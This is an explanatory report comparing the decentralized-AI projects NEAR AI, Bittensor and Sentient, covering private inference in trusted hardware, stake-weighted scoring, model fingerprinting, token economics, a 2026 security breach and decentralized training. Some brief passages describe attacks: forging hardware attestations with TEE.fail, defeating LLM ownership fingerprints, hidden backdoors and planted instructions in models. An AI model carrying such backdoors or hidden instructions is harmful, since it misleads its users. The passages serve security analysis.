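# NEAR AI and the decentralized-AI movement: how it compares with Bittensor and Sentient, what critics say, and its replies

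## What NEAR AI, Bittensor and Sentient each decentralize

Decentralized AI is a loose name for projects that try to build or run artificial intelligence outside the control of a few large companies. NEAR AI sells private access to AI models. Its founder, Illia Polosukhin, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Bittensor is a network that pays people around the world in its own currency for AI work. Sentient develops ways for people who publish a model to keep earning from it. Cryptocurrency investors have financed much of this movement, and each of the three projects has an associated crypto token.

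NEAR AI, Bittensor and Sentient all object to a few companies controlling AI. When Polosukhin (2024) announced NEAR's turn to AI in *User-Owned AI is NEAR*, he objected to a world in which "a few mega-corporations control the most powerful human resource: intelligence." He meant the frontier labs, which train the most capable models and mostly keep them on their own or their partners' servers, where the labs decide the price, the rules and what records are kept.

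A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers each keep a copy of and update by an agreed rule, so that no single owner can rewrite it. A token is a tradable unit on such a ledger, which a network can use to take payments, reward work or allocate votes. Stake is tokens that a holder locks up in return for influence and a share of the rewards. AI models rarely run on the blockchain itself. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten token projects, of which only Cortex ran its models on the chain; the others used ordinary machines for the computing and the chain for accounting. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whereas customers can use a closed model only through its maker's servers.

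An AI project can decentralize four things: training (making the model), inference (running the finished model to get answers), ownership (who has a claim on the model, the data and the income) and governance (who sets the rules). It can decentralize one of these and leave the rest with a single company. NEAR AI, Bittensor and Sentient have made quite different choices about which to decentralize.

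| | Training | Inference | Ownership | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | A plan; it serves models that others trained | Partly: outside hardware can join, the company directs the traffic | Users keep their data and the answers | A private company |
| Bittensor | In some of its markets | In some of its markets | Token holders share in newly issued tokens | Stake decides how work is scored |
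| Sentient | Not the main aim | Anyone can host a published model | Builders keep a paid claim on published models | A foundation, with a token intended to carry votes |

### NEAR AI: private inference run by a company

Polosukhin left Google to start NEAR AI with Alex Skidanov in 2017, aiming to teach machines to write code. He recounted in 2025 on The Cognitive Revolution's *User-Owned AI* that they had too little computing power by one or two orders of magnitude and tried to make up for it with better data. They hired computer science students in developing countries to write small programs for a few dollars a day, but then could not pay them. Students in China had no bank accounts, Ukrainian law forced recipients to sell half of any dollars they received, and PayPal did not operate in some countries. The founders thought a blockchain could serve as a ready-made global payment system,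 but decided during 2018 that no existing one was fast or cheap enough. They set out to build their own, expecting it to take six months, and it went live in October 2020. When language models took off in 2022 and 2023, they began rebuilding an AI team.

That history has left three entities with nearly the same name. The NEAR blockchain is a public network run by independent operators who lock up its token. The NEAR Foundation is a Swiss not-for-profit that holds funds for the network's development, and Polosukhin was its chief executive when he wrote the 2024 announcement. NEAR AI is a business whose legal name, according to its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), is Jasnah Inc., a Delaware corporation. The business and the Foundation still overlap. NEAR AI's company page lists eleven staff, headed by Polosukhin, and two "key contributors" from the Foundation, a head of product marketing and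 a senior lawyer.

Polosukhin calls the goal user-owned AI, which he described in the Cognitive Revolution interview as AI that is "yours, not theirs". He said this requires privacy, because a helpful assistant will need to know nearly everything about its user. It also requires a way to check what went into the model and whether anyone has altered its instructions. His example is a hidden instruction to nudge the user toward a political candidate in conversations about something else, which the user would have no way to notice. On the TWIML AI Podcast's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin*, he proposed proof of which model produced an answer, mathematical guarantees on what an AI agent may do, and open training so that outsiders can look for built-in biases. NEAR AI now makes a narrower promise to developers, offering control over "data, credentials, identity, and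 digital activity" without mentioning how the model was made.

NEAR AI launched private inference, the part that customers can buy, on December 3, 2025 (NEAR AI, 2025). A request to one of its privately hosted models goes as follows.

The user's software encrypts the prompt and sends it to a server with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. NEAR AI uses Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs) that encrypt both memory and the links between chips. Software inside the TEE decrypts the prompt, runs an open-weight model on it and encrypts the answer, which the user decrypts on their own machine. The answer comes with an attestation, a hardware-signed certificate that identifies the running code. In principle, a user can compare the attestation with the published code to check whether NEAR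 AI has swapped the model or added an extra instruction.

Until 2026, users usually checked attestations through NEAR AI's own systems, although the raw evidence was public. In August, NEAR AI (2026) added Intel as a separate verifier. An Intel service checks the signatures, compares the machine's state with Intel's reference values and issues its own signed result. Users no longer have to rely on NEAR AI to verify its own servers, but they do have to trust Intel, which makes the processors, and NVIDIA, which certifies the GPUs.

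How far that trust is justified depends on who has physical access to the machine. Polosukhin argued in 2025 that attacking chips etched at such a small scale would be extremely expensive and would yield only random people's questions. Weeks later, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that bypasses the chip. By attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory, they extracted keys that let them forge Intel's attestations. The attack requires physical access, which is hard to get in a guarded data center, but in a network that admits anyone's hardware, the owners already have it. So the more widely NEAR AI spreads its inference, the more it has to check who its hosts are, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

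Some mathematical methods do not rely on the chip maker, but Polosukhin objects that they are slow. He estimates that they slow a model down at least a thousandfold, while TEEs "usually" slowed it by 1 to 5%. In 2025 he also said that TEE protection worked only within a single machine of eight GPUs.

The overhead figure still holds for well-tuned systems on recent hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on the same eight-GPU machine with protection on and off. A large model lost about 1.5% of its throughput (the text it generates per second) on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, but a single GPU running standard, unadapted software lost 35 to 39%. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and GPU, because every command crosses an encrypted channel. In a stripped-down test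 that sent 181 separate commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced that factor to 1.04. For short answers of 256 tokens (word fragments), the overhead was 14%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, but NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead on its newer B300 chips.

Performance losses are larger on older hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested two models on one H100, the previous generation of NVIDIA chip. Measured the usual way, against the unprotected machine, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%; they report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided by the lower, protected figure. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word. NEAR AI's launch announcement gave an added delay of 5 to 10%,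 above its founder's range of 1 to 5%. A customer should probably read the founder's range as what a careful operator can achieve, and ask which chips and software it assumes.

New hardware is starting to lift the eight-GPU limit. Asad and Grunseid explain that the limit existed because protected GPUs cannot use the fast direct path to another machine, so data must pass through both machines' processors and be encrypted on the way. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat described as the first system to extend this protection over a whole rack, with 72 GPUs. NEAR AI would need such racks to benefit. The old limit is less restrictive than it sounds for the open-weight models NEAR AI serves, since eight of the B200 chips in the 2026 tests hold about 1.46 terabytes and a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte.

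The terms of service that NEAR AI (2026) updated on October 29 describe three routes for requests. The model runs in NEAR AI's own protected hardware only on the "Private TEE" route. An "Attested 3P" request runs in another company's environment over an encrypted channel. An "Incognito" request goes to an outside provider under NEAR AI's account instead of the customer's, with no attestation of the model. This route fits the anonymous access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that NEAR AI announced in February 2026. The provider still receives the prompt, but not the customer's identity unless the prompt reveals it. Customers cannot tell from a model's name alone which route a request took.

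NEAR AI also makes customers who rent protected machines "solely responsible" for verifying the attestation beforehand, and gives no warranty against undiscovered hardware flaws. Many people will reach the service through another company's app and never see an attestation. One such company, Venice, runs one of its encrypted models on NEAR AI's infrastructure. The audit *Is private inference real yet?* found that Venice's published instructions included none of the standard verification steps.

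The last step in a request is payment, which need not involve a blockchain. Customers can buy credits in advance, subscribe by card or, if approved, pay by invoice. They can also pay in digital assets or stake NEAR tokens. Customers who stake keep their tokens and receive usage credits, while the network sends the staking rewards directly to NEAR AI.

Polosukhin told Bankless' *AI, Surveillance, & the Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that he wants computing power spread over many countries, so that service survives if one of them shuts it down. A marketplace launched in February 2026 is a step toward this. Owners of suitable GPUs can offer them, but NEAR AI alone matches each job to a machine and manages the service guarantees. It can also withdraw models, suspend accounts and screen customers against sanctions lists. When it launched its cloud, NEAR AI called a computing layer coordinated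 on the blockchain its "long-term vision".

Decentralized training is further off. In 2025 Polosukhin described a scheme in which people would contribute data or computing power to a model of more than 100 billion parameters and receive a guaranteed share of its income. The interviewer put the estimated cost at $160 million, and Polosukhin said it was falling. For now NEAR AI serves open-weight models that others have trained. This does not fully meet his definition of user-owned AI, because an attestation can prove which weights produced an answer but not what data went into them or whether their maker built in a bias.

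### Bittensor: a market in which stake sets the score

Whereas NEAR AI protects the user of a model, Bittensor organizes the supply of AI work through subnets, which are separate markets, each with its own task and scoring rules. One subnet may pay for answers to prompts, another for storage or model training. The most detailed outside account is *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025). Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which is also a decentralized-AI company.

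Anyone can take up one of several roles. The subnet's creator defines the task and how to judge it. Miners, named after Bitcoin's, run models or store files. Validators test and score the miners. Delegators lock up TAO, Bittensor's token, behind a validator they trust and share in its earnings. When Lui and Sun wrote, miners received 41% of a subnet's newly issued tokens, validators and their delegators another 41%, and the creator 18%. The supply of TAO is capped at 21 million, as Bitcoin's is.

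A validator could cheat by giving high scores to a miner it secretly owns. Bittensor guards against this with a rule called Yuma Consensus, which the network applies every 360 blocks, or roughly every 72 minutes. For each miner, the rule finds the stake-weighted median score, which is effectively the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. It lowers any score above the median to the median, averages the results by stake, and pays miners in proportion.

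Take three validators who hold 60, 30 and 10% of the stake and score a miner 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The plain weighted average would be

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Only 40% of the stake supports a score of 0.5 or more, so the rule sets the benchmark at 0.2. The scores of 0.5 and 0.9 both drop to 0.2, so the majority holder's score alone determines the miner's result of 0.2.

The rule works as its designers intended when stake is more evenly spread. If the same three validators hold 40, 35 and 25% of the stake, those with 60% of it support a score of at least 0.5, which becomes the benchmark. The rule cuts only the 0.9, lowering it to 0.5, and the result is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.38, compared with 0.48 without the cut. This stops a minority from inflating a friend's score, but low scores stay as they are because the rule never raises a score.

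The network also pays validators less when their scores stray from the benchmark. This discourages cheating, but it also discourages honest dissent. A validator who alone notices that a miner is excellent earns less for scoring it highly, while one who copies the majority's scores without testing any miners is paid well. The protection therefore depends on how widely stake is held, and Lui and Sun found that stake is highly concentrated.

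Their data stop on February 12, 2025, the day before an upgrade called Dynamic TAO. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the new TAO each subnet received. The upgrade gave every subnet its own token, which people buy with TAO, and based each subnet's rewards on its token's market price. In November 2025 Bittensor changed the formula again, basing rewards on the net flow of TAO into and out of each subnet. In December the first scheduled halving cut the daily issue of TAO from 7,200 to 3,600. Buyers and sellers now determine how rewards are split among subnets, instead of the large validators, but these changes did not stop Bittensor from cutting scores to a stake-weighted median.

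Bittensor distributes inference and training more widely than NEAR AI or Sentient does. Its evaluation of that work is less decentralized, because each subnet's creator sets the criteria and the largest holders of stake have the most say over who meets them.

### Sentient: open models that still earn for their builders

Sentient wants developers to be able to release a model for download and still charge for its use, a goal that NEAR AI and Bittensor mostly don't pursue. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control of them, since anyone can then run the model without paying. Keeping the weights secret lets the developer charge for access, but the model is then closed. Sentient raised $85 million in 2024 in a round co-led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund.

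Sentient's researchers set out the design in *OML: Open, Monetizable, and Loyal AI* (2024), where "loyal" means that the model serves only the uses its builder has approved. The version they considered practical relies on fingerprints. Before release, the builder trains the model to give specific odd answers to secret questions. A company that wants to host the model puts down a deposit and agrees to get permission and pay for each use. Inspectors then pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the odd answer and there is no record of permission, the host has been caught using it without paying and forfeits the deposit. The host is still physically able to misuse the model, but the threat of a penalty is supposed to make that unprofitable.

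A secret question loses its value once a host has seen it, so a model needs many of them. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such fingerprints into a model of eight billion parameters without noticeably harming it. Later that year, some of the same researchers attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and got past the ownership check in every one while keeping the models useful. This is a serious problem because payment depends on detection. The scheme also does little to stop someone from downloading a model and running it privately without a deposit, because inspectors can't question a service that isn't public.

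Sentient's releases so far have been more conventional. They include Dobby, a family of models adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama; Open Deep Search, a tool that lets a language model search the web; and ROMA, a framework that splits a task among several AI agents. Meta had already done the expensive training for Llama centrally before Sentient adapted it into Dobby. Sentient intends its token, SENT, which began trading in January 2026, for payments, rewards to builders and voting.

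Polosukhin and Sentient thus use "ownership" in nearly opposite senses. Polosukhin treats the user as the owner, who should not have to answer to the model's maker, while Sentient treats the maker as the owner, who should be able to collect payment from whoever runs the model.

None of the three has made the joint training of large models its main business. Other groups have, notably Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis and Covenant AI. Covenant AI trained on Bittensor subnets, which have their own traded tokens. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis had not issued a tradable token by the end of 2025.

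## Whether the tokens do useful work and the control is really shared

Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis began joint training without a tradable token, which raises the question of why other projects need one. Critics say the tokens exist mainly to be sold. Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, uses the phrase "illusion of decentralized AI" for projects that have a token, a voting scheme and computers in many places, while a few founders and investors still control the training, the data and the upgrades. Many of the projects he reviewed offered much the same service as an ordinary AI company, with token payments and voting added.

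His core review leaves out NEAR because its token was not first presented as an AI token. The criticism may still apply to NEAR, but he did not test whether it does.

Mafrur also cites research that found AI-related tokens made abnormal gains, peaking above 41% within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although ChatGPT used none of them. Another analysis Mafrur cites, of 891 tokens of all kinds on the Ethereum blockchain, found that their average use for their stated purpose had fallen by 90% since 2017, while speculation had grown.

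### What a token adds

A simpler objection is that neither private inference nor shared training needs a token. NEAR AI's customers can pay by card, and their privacy comes from the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have no tokens, yet Andrew Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) notes that both have published white papers on private inference and that OpenAI is now testing it.

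Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed blockchain-based markets for data and models in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* and found it unclear what decentralization changes apart from how people pay. Either the operator or the sellers set the prices, as in ordinary online markets. They add that none of the voting methods popular in crypto strictly requires a blockchain. This criticism comes partly from inside the industry, since several of them work at blockchain companies and industry partners help fund the institute behind the survey.

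There is still a case for tokens. NEAR's founders did have trouble paying students abroad, though a stablecoin, a token pegged to the dollar, would solve that without each project issuing its own currency. Allen and colleagues also discuss economic research on commitment. A platform's promise never to show more ads is hard to believe while the platform can reverse it. Handing the decision to users in a verifiable way makes the promise credible, but only if the platform really gives up control.

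Unlike a stablecoin, a project's own token can pay for work before the project has any customers. Bittensor does this on a large scale. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) puts the value of new tokens going to Bittensor's 128 subnets at about $1.2 million a day in March 2026, when all TAO was worth $3.4 billion. At that rate the supply grows by about 13% a year, so existing holders pay for the subsidy through dilution. These payments are not evidence that anyone wants to buy the work, though there is nothing improper about funding work ahead of revenue, as start-up investors also do.

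The subsidy also follows the money that traders put into each subnet, and the design of the market distorts that signal. Each subnet has a pool holding TAO and the subnet's own token, and the price is the first quantity divided by the second. A buyer adds TAO and takes out subnet tokens, and the rules keep the product of the two quantities constant. For a small purchase, the price therefore rises by about

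2 × (TAO added) / (TAO already in the pool).

Adding 10 TAO to a pool of 1,000 raises the price by 2%, but adding the same amount to a pool of 100 raises it by 21%. When participants put their newly issued tokens back into a small subnet, its price can jump even if its AI hasn't improved.

Maymin tested this on daily prices from February 2025 to March 2026. The tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by an average of 1.01% a day. His formula implied that halving the supply of new TAO should halve the gap. After the supply halved in December 2025, the gap fell from 1.17% to 0.51%. Much of the apparent success of small subnets thus seems to be a mechanical effect of how much new TAO is issued. Few investors could have profited from the gap, because in such small pools trading costs exceeded the gains on a portfolio of $100,000. Maymin co-owns a project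 on Bittensor, so he has no obvious reason to make the network look bad.

According to Bittensor's *Releases*, upgrades in July 2026 changed the formula again, tying rewards to token prices once more and sharply reducing them for subnets that fall below a demand threshold set by the market. That should stop some payments to idle subnets, but market prices still determine who gets the rest.

### Who controls Bittensor

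The best measurements of how concentrated control of Bittensor is come from Lui and Sun of FLock.io. They collected 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets (accounts on the blockchain) and all 64 subnets that existed at the time. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority of the stake, enough to decide how the network scores everyone's work.

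The 90% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it includes miners, who need stake much less than validators do. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. That is still very concentrated for a network that relies on an honest majority of stake.

Lui and Sun also measured how closely participants' rewards tracked their stake and their performance, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Miners' rewards correlated 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. Validators' rewards correlated 0.8 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.5 with performance. Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality.

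The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A miner who does good work and leaves the earnings staked will end up with both high rewards and high stake, even if the stake did nothing to bring in the rewards. The paper's measure of performance is also Bittensor's own "trust" score, which reflects agreement among validators. If the validators are poor judges, a low correlation between rewards and trust does not show that good work goes unpaid. An independent test of the miners' output would be better evidence.

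Wallet counts are an imperfect measure of ownership, since one person can own many wallets and one wallet can hold tokens for many people. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared two well-known crypto tokens over the same 90 days and found an apparent sixfold gap in ownership concentration, which came from how much of its own supply each project held. Bittensor's concentration is not unusual for crypto, though that is a weak defense for a network presented as an alternative to concentrated power. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one holder has everything. Lui and Sun's average for Bittensor stake was 0.98, and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports values above 0.99 for token ownership in four large projects outside AI, including Uniswap and Aave.

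Concentration fell as subnets grew and aged, then leveled off after about six months at roughly the level of a subnet with twelve equal holders. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake each wallet can hold, though a large holder could presumably split its stake among several wallets. Their data predate the Dynamic TAO upgrade, so the percentages describe the older network. They expected the upgrade to change the results materially.

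The argument over control became public on April 9, 2026, when Covenant AI, which had trained a large model on Bittensor, announced that it was leaving. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that he accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending rewards to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company. TAO fell 15% within two hours. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reported that Covenant AI itself sold about 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million.

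Steeves replied the next day in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), saying that he could not suspend rewards and had no privileges beyond those of any TAO holder. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism.

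The two accounts of the rewards may both be true. Steeves acknowledged that under the flow-based formula then in force, any sale of a subnet's tokens reduced its share of the rewards. He may well have had no way to switch the rewards off directly, but a holder with enough tokens can cut a subnet's income by selling.

Steeves did not answer Dare's claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves upgrades, and the claim is hard for outsiders to verify. Bittensor's *Governance* page states that there is "no on-chain voting today", although Allen and colleagues describe the network as governed by token-weighted voting. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control changes to the network's software. Whoever holds those keys can rewrite the rules by which everyone else earns, so Bittensor's governance is centralized whether or not Dare is right about Steeves.

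Bittensor has designed a replacement. About 20 approved members could propose changes, and two of the three key holders would have to agree. A panel of at most 32 voters would then have a day or two to object, and a proposal would take effect automatically unless at least 51% voted against it. Half the seats would go to the owners of the highest-priced subnets and half to the largest stakeholders on the root network, the part of Bittensor that sits above the subnets. The panel would be a real check on the three key holders, but it would consist of the people who already have the most at stake.

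This system is behind schedule. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that Steeves, who goes by Const online, had promised it for the summer. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on August 3, still described it as undeployed, and none of the upgrades Bittensor lists from then through October introduced it. Steeves's wider roadmap targets full decentralization by December 2027, according to Patricia Miller's *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization* (2026).

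Bittensor moved faster on the ownership of subnets. On the night Covenant AI left, Steeves announced that ownership would depend on how long a team commits its tokens. Bittensor released a version of this in July, and a holder who locks up enough of a subnet's tokens can now take it over. This gives investors some recourse when a team leaves, but it also means that a wealthy holder could buy control of a subnet from the people who built it.

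### NEAR AI's case for a token

Polosukhin defends tokens as a way to raise money without answering to shareholders. In his June 2026 interview with Bankless, he said OpenAI began as a foundation and turned toward profit because a foundation could not raise the capital it needed. He said OpenAI should have launched a token. Crypto foundations can raise capital this way, and in his view it keeps them on the user's side because "the token holders are the users".

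He is right that OpenAI's need for capital pulled it away from its original structure. His remedy also assumes that the token holders are the users and that holding the token gives them a say over the AI.

It is doubtful that the NEAR token does useful work for NEAR AI. People can pay by card, or use NEAR AI's models through Venice or the Brave browser, without owning any tokens, and others can buy the token in the hope that its price will rise without ever using the AI. Large token holders can also want a return on their money, as shareholders do.

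NEAR AI's legal form is a problem for the second assumption. The business is separate from the blockchain, and owning the token does not mean owning shares in the company. *NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance* (Brooks, 2026) gives an example of what NEAR's governance does decide. In a decision reported on November 3, the governance body approved lowering the maximum growth of the token supply from 2.5% to 1.6% a year, subject to ratification by a security council and adoption by the network's operators. That decision matters to token holders, but it gives them no say over which models NEAR AI offers, what it charges or whose account it suspends.

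The token's one financial link to the company is the staking rewards that customers give up in exchange for usage credits. Since the network pays those rewards at least partly in new tokens, holders who do not stake help fund the service through dilution. If the cut goes ahead, each staked token will bring NEAR AI less. So the token helps finance the company, as Polosukhin says it should, but it does not give the people who bear the cost control over the company.

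Usage would be a better measure of the business's success than the token's price, and the available evidence points to a small market. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, handles about 25 trillion word fragments a day. Miller estimates that providers using trusted execution environments together handle 0.5% of that or less. This leaves out customers who reach NEAR AI directly or through other apps, so it may considerably understate the company's business. Even so, anyone who buys the token for its link to private AI is probably betting on future growth.

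### The November 2026 breach

NEAR AI also replies that customers can check the product for themselves, an argument that does not depend on tokens. That argument was tested in November 2026, when an intruder broke into its systems.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, traced the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that runs the models on its servers. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, including names and email addresses, from a system behind a chat product that NEAR AI had retired. The intruder also reached 18 AI agents on an older system outside the protected hardware and took chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' access keys had been exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened the chat product's stored conversations or uploaded files.

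Few people were affected, but the breach exposed a limit in the confidentiality that is central to what NEAR AI sells. On November 8 the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator and host, but not from a flaw in the software inside the protected area.

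Attestation could not have prevented this. The flaw was in the code that NEAR AI meant to run, so a customer who checked the certificate that day would presumably have found nothing wrong. Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. Similarly, Allen and colleagues say that even someone with all of a model's weights has no generally effective way to find a hidden backdoor.

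Miller reports that teemoon, an outside developer that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing every version of the company's server software since July. Teemoon warned in August, and again in September, that part of the model server was poorly protected. It acknowledges that its audits did not find the specific flaws that the intruder later combined.

Volunteers do most of these reviews. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, a component that NEAR AI shares with its competitor Phala. He knows of no private-inference provider with a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) that covers these systems. He admits that volunteers miss things. Four volunteer reviews since March, including his own, missed a weakness in Venice's encryption that could have let anyone controlling Venice's servers read the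 answers. Another researcher reported it in November.

The same month, OpenRouter disconnected three AI providers, apparently including Phala, after a test by the security researcher HD Moore. He had planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers, and someone tried to use them. Miller found that the breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the hardware protection, which would otherwise have stopped the leak. Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion word fragments a day through OpenRouter, most of its traffic, but received none after November 11.

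NEAR AI responded quickly by revoking sessions and credentials, fixing the flaw on all its servers, contacting the users it knew to be affected and reporting the problem to the SGLang project. It also promised to examine the software inside the protected area as rigorously as the protection.

NEAR AI's claim that outsiders can check its product holds up in part. Because NEAR AI publishes its code and configurations, teemoon spotted a weakness three months before the breach, which it could not have done with a closed provider. But the warning did not lead to a fix in time, and most customers don't have the skill or time to read server code. They depend on someone else to do it well and on NEAR AI to act on the results. The incident report did not announce a new professional audit or a bounty.

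## Whether decentralized networks can match the leading labs' compute

Checking the software that runs a model is of limited use if the model is too weak for the job. Training a strong model takes a lot of computing power, and skeptics doubt that decentralized networks can gather enough of it or use it well over ordinary internet connections. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz recalls an October 2025 debate in which a leading researcher compared decentralized training to "fighting gravity". Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos trains models this way on Bittensor, took the other side. Experiments since then suggest that engineers can work around slow connections, but the shortage of hardware is much harder to fix.

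### Why slow connections matter

In the simplest form of shared training, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of a batch of text. Each machine calculates a small adjustment to every parameter. The machines then average their adjustments, so that all the copies stay identical, and start on the next batch. Dedicated cables make this exchange very fast inside a data center, but it can take days over home internet.

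The research group Epoch AI works through an example in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters and went through about 235,000 such updates. For each one, a machine would have to send its adjustments and receive the averaged ones, at 32 bits per parameter. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, that takes

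2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

At eight days each, 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, which gives an idea of how much traffic the newer methods have to remove.

### How to send less

The first remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change. They trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. That would cut Epoch AI's figure from 5,000 years to ten.

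The copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and this lowers quality more as the number of machines grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued up to 10,000 machines, the network would need about six times as much compute as a data center to reach the same result. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, since no one has tried it at that scale.

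A second remedy is to compress what the machines do send. Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model with a method called SparseLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method divides most of the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine saves the changes it leaves out and adds them to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent. Because the machines also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell about 4,400-fold.

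Both methods still require every participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant AI's run, each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. Few people could afford that, although the run was open to anyone.

Splitting the model lowers that barrier. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next machine. Macrocosmos did this in Orion-100B, a 2026 test with a 100-billion-parameter model. It spread each copy over 16 single GPUs and compressed the results passed between them from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. The method suits large models because, as layers get wider, the calculation inside them grows faster than the data passed between them. But the machines depend on one another much more closely than when each has its own copy.

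Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after the main training, is easier to spread out. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts often takes more than 90% of the time, and the machines that do it never need to contact each other.

In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Erfan Miahi describes a test of decentralized training by his company, Pluralis. Fourteen Macs in four countries did most of the work by generating the model's attempts at answers, but the learning still happened on a single data-center chip, a B200. The Macs stored the model's parameters in rounded form, and most adjustments were too small to change the rounded values. The B200 therefore sent only the values that had changed, which made each update about 110 times smaller than the full model. The model's score on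 questions about biomedical papers rose from 29% to 63%.

Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in a similar way for its INTELLECT-2 model, but ran the larger follow-up, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

All these shortcuts reduce quality somewhat, but so far the loss looks modest. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet, is about as capable as a conventional model from the same period that used similar compute. It concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit decentralized training soon, although many of the methods haven't been tested at scale or in combination.

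### How much hardware the networks have

At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest models at the time. Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network, Covenant AI's, ran at about 1/300 of the speed a frontier data center could reach.

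The largest decentralized training runs, however, had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or around the middle of 2031. The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. If decentralized runs grew 10-fold a year, the gap would halve each year, and catching up would take about ten years.

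Epoch AI doubts that the networks can keep up their growth for long enough. The largest data centers in late 2025 each held less than 2% of the world's AI chips, and many chips elsewhere may sit idle for long periods, but a network has to persuade the chips' owners to join. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins on people's own computers. At its peak speed, it would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's network is a more hopeful comparison, since it uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could train a frontier model of late 2025.

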